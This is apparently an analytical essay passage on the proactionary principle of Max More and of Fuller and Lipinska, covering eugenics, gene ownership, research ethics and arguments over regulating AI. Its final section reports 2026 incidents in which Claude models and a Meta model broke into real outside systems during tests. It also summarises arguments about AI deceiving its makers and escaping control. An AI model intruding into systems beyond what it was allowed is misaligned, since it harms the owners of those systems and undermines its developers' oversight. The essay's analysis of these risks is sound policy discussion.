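Fuller and Lipinska write of their biological programme, "Yes, this is eugenics," but they reject both the old state-authoritarian kind and a free market in designer babies. They complain that humans deliberately bred animals and plants for centuries but left their own inheritance to laws that passed capital down family lines. In *Proactionary Biology*, their chapter on the subject, they assume that people can revisit "paths not taken" in history.

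Fuller described the path he has in mind in an exchange with philosophy students in Texas, which Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues (2014) published as *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0*. Before the Nazis, he said, eugenics was largely a movement of middle-class socialists. They wanted to find out which rich people were living off capital they had not earned and which poor people had talent but no capital, and then to move resources accordingly. By his account, "equality of opportunity" began as a eugenic slogan.

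Such a policy depends on measuring talent. When a student, Lauren Griffith, objected that school test scores track neighbourhood wealth, Fuller agreed that no current measure was adequate and argued for building better ones. The lack of an adequate measure is a large gap in a plan to reallocate resources by ability. Genetics adds to the problem. The blog review *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, published on Utopia or Dystopia, cites the writer Ramez Naam's point that thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, and that changing them may raise the risk of schizophrenia. The reviewer also complains that Fuller and Lipinska hardly discuss protections for children, although eugenics has historically targeted reproduction.

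A patent can give a company exclusive use of a gene and shut out the person it came from. In the fourth chapter, Fuller and Lipinska propose to reverse this with "hedgenetics", a collective right to own genes, joined to a duty to look after them. The name comes from hedge funds, because ownership would protect carriers against shifts in the value of their genetic information. For example, if forty families shared a mutation that protected them from heart disease, they could hold the rights together and bargain with any drug company that wanted to study them.

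Fuller and Lipinska argue that without patents there is no regulation, and that a victim of abuse has no law to invoke. This overlooks laws on privacy and consent, which can protect people's bodies without turning them into assets. Scalambrino worries that legislators might allow the patents first and never transfer them to the carriers, who would then be capital that somebody else owns. He also doubts that people who agreed to treat themselves as capital would want popular opinion to influence what happens to it. David and Meredith find the scheme paradoxical, and ask why it should be called intellectual property at all if groups hold their genes collectively so that the knowledge passes straight into the public domain.

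The last chapter also asks how citizens might participate actively in science, as a "right" or a "duty". Fuller presents this as a fourth stage in the growth of an American proactionary state, after the Progressive movement, the New Deal and the Great Society of the 1960s. The book closes with a "Proactionary Manifesto", which fits his suggestion in the 2013 debate that committed people on both sides should organise as parties do, so that everyone else can see the choice. He cautioned that getting elites to write a manifesto was very different from winning elections with it.

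### A volunteer gets hurt

If a healthy woman of thirty volunteered to test a brain implant meant to improve memory and it left her with epilepsy, More's clauses and Fuller and Lipinska's programme would treat her differently. Seasteading, which Fuller's Guardian article offers as a concrete proactionary proposal, falls between the two. Ships with laboratories would float just outside the territorial waters of countries such as the United States, and vetted people would sign private contracts to run or join experiments too risky to be approved ashore.

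| | More's principle | Research ship | Fuller and Lipinska's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits the trial? | She and the company, unless objectors show likely and severe harm | She and the company, by contract | The state, which also encourages people to volunteer |
| Who pays her? | The company, if it is liable | Whoever the contract names | The company or the treasury, under public rules on compensation |
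| Who owns the results? | Whoever the contract names, probably the company | The public, if the company accepts Fuller's condition | The public, while she and fellow carriers keep rights in their genes |

Some of these entries are inferences. More's clauses do not cover ownership, and Fuller calls for "adequate compensation" in his essay on the welfare state without saying who would pay it. Who pays matters most to the injured woman. A company may go bankrupt, and most start-ups would close while she still had epilepsy, so a promise of compensation is unreliable unless the state guarantees it.

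Fuller would allow the ships only if all their outcomes, good or bad, enter the public domain, which is a sound condition. If the implant injures one person in a hundred and five ships each test it in secret on a hundred people, about five people are injured to learn what one published trial could have shown. But investors finance such ships partly to own the discoveries, so the condition removes much of their reason to invest unless a state pays for the research or forces them to publish. This is a good argument for Fuller's version over a purely private one.

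### Whether the duty overrides consent

Critics fear that if citizens have a duty to take part in science, the state may enrol people who haven't volunteered. The bioethicist Carl Elliott raised this concern in a New Scientist review, part of which appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *A manifesto for playing god with human evolution*. He quotes Fuller and Lipinska as expecting "mass surveillance and experimentation", and as accepting that many people "may turn out to have been used or sacrificed for science". Elliott points out that today's research rules exist because doctors abused vulnerable groups. In a passage Scalambrino quotes, he says the issue is who exactly will take the risks.

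Fuller and Lipinska do, however, speak of letting willing volunteers join cutting-edge research, and they disown authoritarian eugenics. The line about sacrifice could describe people who agreed to a trial that went badly. Scalambrino defends the pair by saying that they are responding to eugenic projects already under way, and that a right or duty to science may stop a paternalistic state from shielding citizens from opportunities. This works as an argument for a right, but a duty is different because it doesn't leave people free to decline.

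Fuller's own remarks make the worry hard to dismiss. He told the Breakthrough Institute that he had "no principled objection to the coercive exercise of power", as long as those with power declare a positive goal by which others can judge them. When Facebook altered the news feeds of 700,000 users to study their emotions, he thought the problem was mainly one of rhetoric. He guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if the company had promised them the findings, but such a guess is no substitute for asking them. According to Utopia or Dystopia, the book also proposes that society honour those who suffer for innovation much as it honours soldiers, a comparison that adds to the worry because armies have often relied on conscripts.

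Even without force, people could be pressured into accepting enhancements. Fuller told the Texas students that by the end of the century, wanting to stay "normal" would not be an acceptable reason for refusing one. He listed the lack of a reasonable way to opt out as a serious problem with transhumanism, then concluded that such problems define the human condition. Elsewhere he said the thing to watch was what happens to people who wish to remain unenhanced. He recognizes the danger but does not give the individual a veto. More's principle handles this better because it starts from personal freedom, and Fuller and Lipinska could borrow its veto and still keep their compensation scheme and public results.

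### Fuller's later uses of the idea

Fuller has since applied the principle to the threat of human extinction. In a 2016 article for IEET, a transhumanist institute, he answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) had warned about AI that humans could not control. Fuller compared the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability. He argued that humans lack the power to build a weapon that would kill everyone and could recover from any lesser mistake. He preferred the approach of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who asked how to rebuild after a war that killed a quarter or half of the world's population. Fuller says that preparing for such a war produced the internet and so was worthwhile even though the war never came.

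Planning for recovery makes sense only if a disaster leaves survivors, and Fuller asserts that it will without arguing for it. The philosopher Robert Frodeman published "Anti-Fuller" in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in 2015, and he makes this objection in *Blank and Pitiless* (2020), his review of Fuller's *Nietzschean Meditations* in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that technology has been able to destroy humanity since the atom bomb, so earlier recoveries are poor evidence that we would recover from the next mistake. He adds that the workers whose lives were sacrificed to the industrial revolution would hardly have agreed to it for the pleasure of later generations. His other argument, that immortals could not care for one another, is weaker, because people who never age could still be injured or lonely.

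In the review *Meditations on a Theme*, Hewitt (2020), a former student of Fuller's, called the Western response to the covid pandemic "up-wing" because governments directed it from above, and thought that scientific risk-taking on humans now seemed highly desirable. But the same governments also took precautions on a vast scale by closing schools and shops to prevent infections, so the up-down axis does not classify the response very well.

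Fuller treats AI more as part of humanity's future than as a threat to it. He told the Texas students that machines would probably come to count as human, and in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist* he criticised the philosopher Stefan Sorgner for dismissing AI's aspirations, which he thought would put Sorgner on the wrong side of history. In 2014, the AI danger he took most seriously was systems that work against their users without warning, such as trading algorithms that their owners do not understand. His principle suits that danger much better than it suits extinction, because people survive a market crash and can then work out who owes what to whom.

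## The principle in arguments over regulating AI

Fuller was most comfortable with AI dangers that people survive. Max More addressed fatal dangers in 2023, when prominent researchers were calling for a halt to the most advanced AI. In his essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", he argued that anyone who counts the danger of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) should also count what humanity would lose without it. He listed obstacles between today's AI and a catastrophe and proposed safeguards that do not need a new regulator.

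### Courts and insurers instead of an agency

More summarised his proposals in a comment under *The rise of AI* (2023), a blog post by the futurist David Wood. He would hold the makers and users of AI to account through existing liability law, including product recalls, and through property law, contracts and insurance. He most wanted to avoid a central Department of AI. He thinks such agencies nearly always regulate harmfully because of the incentives their officials face and because industries capture them, and he gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic case. He had already warned in his 2005 lecture that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone, and had suggested industry standards, self-regulation, public report cards and pressure from ethical investors.

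Liability suits a technology that nobody understands well, because a court can wait until harm occurs and then determine who caused it. American courts are now testing this approach. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counts a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to wrongful deaths, mental distress and a public nuisance. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI providers, argues in the article that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to restrain AI companies while Washington is deadlocked.

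Existing law may be too narrow, however. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that negligence is the only route to liability that current law clearly offers, and that courts ask narrow questions when they assess it. If a driver runs someone over in a large SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer followed normal safety practice, but not whether it should have built so powerful a system. More allows for "clarified" law, which could include letting courts ask broader questions. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for companies could hurt the people it should protect, because what the law can usefully demand depends on what insurers can cover.

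Very large harms make this worse. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $1 billion on prevention, while society would want it to spend up to $100 billion. If the damage is human extinction, no one would survive to bring or face a lawsuit.

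### Wood's objections and More's concession

Wood shared More's hopes for advanced AI but thought More's essay offered only two choices, stopping or rushing ahead. He compared the situation to that of a traveller who sees fertile land across a dangerous river and can also look for a good place to build a bridge. More replied that he had never argued for speed without safety measures. He said that the last part of his essay listed measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing, and that someone who wanted speed regardless of the risks would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. More is right about this, and his principle has allowed for proportionate restrictions since 2004.

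Wood's argument about probability was stronger. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe: the AI must have real intelligence, be agentic, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight are necessary and each has a 50% chance, multiplying them gives 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Wood objected that disaster could come in many ways, such as through hacking, a design flaw or an unforeseen interaction between several AIs, so people should add probabilities instead of multiplying them.

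The probability of disaster by one route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the earlier ones. The probabilities of the different routes must then be combined. If a route needs three steps with a 30% chance each, its probability is 0.3³, or 2.7%. With four independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.973⁴, or about 10%. Krishnan's list also includes conditions that may not be necessary for a catastrophe. For example, several AIs could do as much damage as a unique one. Each unnecessary condition given a 50% chance halves the final estimate.

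More said he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up presenting his obstacles without doing so. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but conceded that for the full range of AI risks Wood's "additive approach makes a lot of sense". This matters for his principle because he also said that the proactionary approach applies to all AI risks, and a danger that fails the test of significant probability on one route may pass it when regulators consider all the routes together.

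Wood's last objection was that regulation should distinguish harm from ruin. People can allow local failures and learn from them, but they should investigate potentially global failures beforehand. More replied that he distrusts agencies. Even if he is right about nuclear regulators, that is a reason to design a better institution, and it does not show how anyone could learn from an error that kills everyone.

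### A slower Singularity

In 2025, More wrote about the Singularity, the idea that AI will soon bring change too fast for people to follow, in his newsletter, Extropic Thoughts. In his summary of "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" (June 2025), reproduced by the newsletter directory Reletter, he says that economics and other non-technical factors will slow the practical effects of AI. In "The Non-Singular Singularity" (August 2025), he asked whether people could keep change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. A reply under the essay, apparently his, says that AI has so far shown no sign of speeding up economic growth.

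He expressed the same view in a recorded conversation with the writer Giulio Prisco. Prisco writes in *A conversation with Max More* that More doubted large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. Regulation and culture tend to make new technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

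If More is right about the pace, societies will have time to notice and correct mistakes, which supports his preference for learning by acting. But a slow pace weakens his argument from opportunity cost. If superintelligence takes decades to arrive and change medicine, it will save few of the people who are dying now, so a short delay would do less harm than he suggests.

### The debate of January 2026

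More defended the principle against Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online discussion organised by the Human+ AI Project on 9 January 2026. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, presented More as the advocate of the proactionary principle and Yudkowsky as the advocate of a global halt. The other speakers were Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and futurist, and Natasha Vita-More.

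Yudkowsky's best argument was about verification. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said that any superintelligence whose makers do not understand its inner workings would end in disaster. An AI that says the right things while weak gives little assurance about what it will do once it is much smarter than its makers. Giving it many goals would not help, since a thousand goals indifferent to people are as dangerous as one. He had more hope for making humans smarter, because many humans start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed that way.

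More asked why many AIs with different training and under different pressures should all turn against humanity, and why none would settle for a good-enough result or a compromise. He thought the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book were good storytelling, but with a conclusion fixed in advance. His questions fairly challenge the certainty claimed in the book's title. They give weaker support to his own case, because one hostile system could be enough to cause disaster, and many AIs that disagree with each other might still compromise at humanity's expense.

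Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides with the transhumanists, adds that people are black boxes to one another too. This is true, but no single person can overpower all the others, and people have long experience of what others want.

More also objected to the harm that enforcing a halt would do. Yudkowsky would have the United States and China agree that nobody builds superintelligence, and bomb the data centres of any country that broke the agreement. More feared that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development. Sandberg pointed out that dull treaties greatly influence what governments do, but that inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant more easily than an AI project, particularly as AI needs less and less hardware. If he is right, a ban would have to become more intrusive over time, and More's principle requires its supporters to count that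 against the ban.

Sandberg himself preferred layers of imperfect safeguards, the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer covers gaps in the one before. He admitted that such a system would eventually fail. Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people try to make machines respect human preferences but also give some weight to the machines' preferences. Both proposals fit More's principle better than a ban does, but Sandberg's admission is serious if a single failure could be fatal.

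According to Stellar Moments, More also argued that language models were reaching the limits of scaling, were running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. Mathematical results the following autumn refuted the last claim. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the same month AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.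 Anthropic (2026) says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. More may still be right that hospitals and companies will adopt AI slowly, because adoption there has to get past regulators and purchasing departments, which a proof does not. But he can no longer argue that superintelligence is improbable on the grounds that AI lacks originality.

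### What delay costs

More's strongest point in the debate was that everyone is already dying of ageing, so blocking an AI that could cure it would also kill people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument with numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if left untreated.

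Bostrom finds that launching superintelligence at once, rather than never, would raise people's life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation was below 97%. Cannon (2026), in *We're Either Gonna Die Really Soon, or Live Practically Forever*, quotes this result with some irony and remarks that the tech companies will surely not object. If people have *L* years left without superintelligence and *M* years if they survive its launch, and the risk of immediate death is *p*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × *M* is larger than *L*, so *p* must be below 1 − *L*/*M*. A threshold of 97% therefore implies that survivors live about 33 times as long, so someone with 40 years left would expect more than 1,300 if they survived.

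The result depends heavily on its assumptions. It counts only people now alive and leaves out everyone who would never be born after an extinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that the paper should have stated such assumptions up front, and another pointed out that its title mentions "Existing People". Comparing only now and never also makes delay look worse than it is, because a society that waits ten years can still build the technology afterwards. Wood, writing later on his blog dw2, suggests treating ageing with biotechnology and existing kinds of AI instead. Nobody knows whether that would work, but if it has a fair chance, More cannot blame a ban on superintelligence for every death from ageing.

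### Permissionless innovation, techno-optimism and e/acc

Several other opponents of AI regulation sound like More without citing his principle as their source. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer calls his position "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to experiment by default unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) places him among supporters of an "innovation principle", at the opposite end of the debate from strict precaution. His default is almost the same as More's first clause, but this does not show that he took the idea from More, and internet engineers and policy writers used the phrase "permissionless innovation" before Thierer made it his slogan. He also expects people to deal with most problems after they appear, whereas More asks decision-makers to forecast them,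 consult the people affected and compare alternatives beforehand.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is further from More. In a 2023 essay, he compared campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists who sincerely supported the American ban on alcohol, and companies that would profit from regulation to the bootleggers who sold alcohol illegally. This resembles More's worry about captured agencies, and Andreessen agreed that the arguments for regulation deserved an answer on their merits. He is less patient in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published later that year, which lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and treats slowing AI down as a kind of killing. Its closing list of "patron saints" includes Kevin Kelly and Ray Kurzweil but not More, so there is at most an indirect link. The manifesto also has no equivalent of More's clause on proportionality.

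*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) criticises both Andreessen and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, for treating the future of AI as largely fixed unless people adopt their remedies. The paper recommends rules based on observed outcomes and broad public participation. Its criticism mostly does not apply to More's later drafts, because they call for input from affected parties and for decisions that people can revisit.

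Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. A commentary in Ecstatic Integration links it to More's circle through the philosopher Nick Land and others at Warwick, who developed "a nihilist version" of Extropianism in the 1990s. The movement's founding text, quoted in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, distinguishes e/acc from transhumanism because e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life. E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that capture ever more energy. More's principle asks whether a technology is good for people and other intelligent beings, which cannot be determined from a thermodynamic trend.

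Guillaume Verdon, who promoted e/acc online as "Beff Jezos", named his chip company Extropic. More's institute made "extropy" a slogan in the 1990s, but the word is also an obvious opposite of "entropy" and suits a company whose chips compute with thermal noise. The name alone is therefore weak evidence that the principle influenced Verdon. More announced an essay on effective accelerationism in November 2024, and his question of how to avoid an intelligence explosion is one an accelerationist would be unlikely to ask.

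Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, resembles the principle in some ways. It says that the state may restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. As in More's first clause, the burden of proof is on whoever wants the restriction. But the wording comes from the test American courts use to protect constitutional rights, so More's influence isn't needed to explain the likeness. The Act also requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, a precaution More could accept. It does not include the most distinctive part of his principle, the requirement to estimate the benefits lost through a restriction.

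### A ban on superintelligence under More's clauses

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debate the proposal. Applying More's clauses to it leads to a fairly clear verdict, but that verdict depends on a word he never defined.

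The Institute would keep the ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, which puts the burden of proof on developers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) would also require developers to show that a system is safe, both at deployment and for as long as it runs. Max More would ask the Institute to prove its case first.

Human extinction would be severe by any standard, and since nobody can adapt to it, More's discount for adaptation does not apply. Its probability is harder to assess. Supporters of a moratorium ask, in Bostrom's paraphrase, whether it would be wildly irresponsible to accept even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation. That chance is surely "significant", but the figure is a judgment that many experts reject, and More wants decisions to follow the available science. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that precautionary regulation applies precisely when the scientific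 debate is unsettled, whereas More's rule lets development continue under the same uncertainty.

**Proportionality.** The ban would leave medical AI and ordinary chatbots alone, which counts in its favour. But officials would also have to consider milder measures, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and end all deaths at once, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million deaths, at 170,000 a day. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because no technology would end all deaths overnight, and it would be much lower still if future generations counted.

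The calculation also assumes that everyone obeys. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that a perfectly coordinated humanity could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of uncontrolled AI, but that companies and countries are racing each other instead. A ban that stopped only the careful developers might increase the danger.

The Institute sets conditions for lifting the ban but no date for reviewing it, and a consensus might never form. More would want a review at a fixed date, while a mistake could still be corrected. This is his most useful amendment, and the Institute could accept it without giving up the ban.

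Read literally, More's principle rules out the prohibition as long as the probability of disaster is in dispute. If the severity of a ruinous outcome were enough on its own to justify restrictions, the principle could support a delay, provided it had a review date and there was strong evidence that rivals would comply.

More's principle also gives "known and proven" threats priority over hypothetical ones, and the security incidents of 2026 fit partly into each category. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found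 no attempt at concealment. CNN (2026) reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed one of its models also entered a real company's systems during a test.

Unauthorised intrusion by AI agents is therefore a known and proven threat. Under More's own clauses it deserves priority now, and measures such as strict isolation of tests and liability for break-ins would be easy to justify. Extinction by a superintelligence remains hypothetical, but the incidents are evidence about one step towards it, because they show capable models acting harmfully against their developer's intentions. More's clause has no category for a partly proven threat, and regulators who wait for full proof may not get it until the disaster happens.
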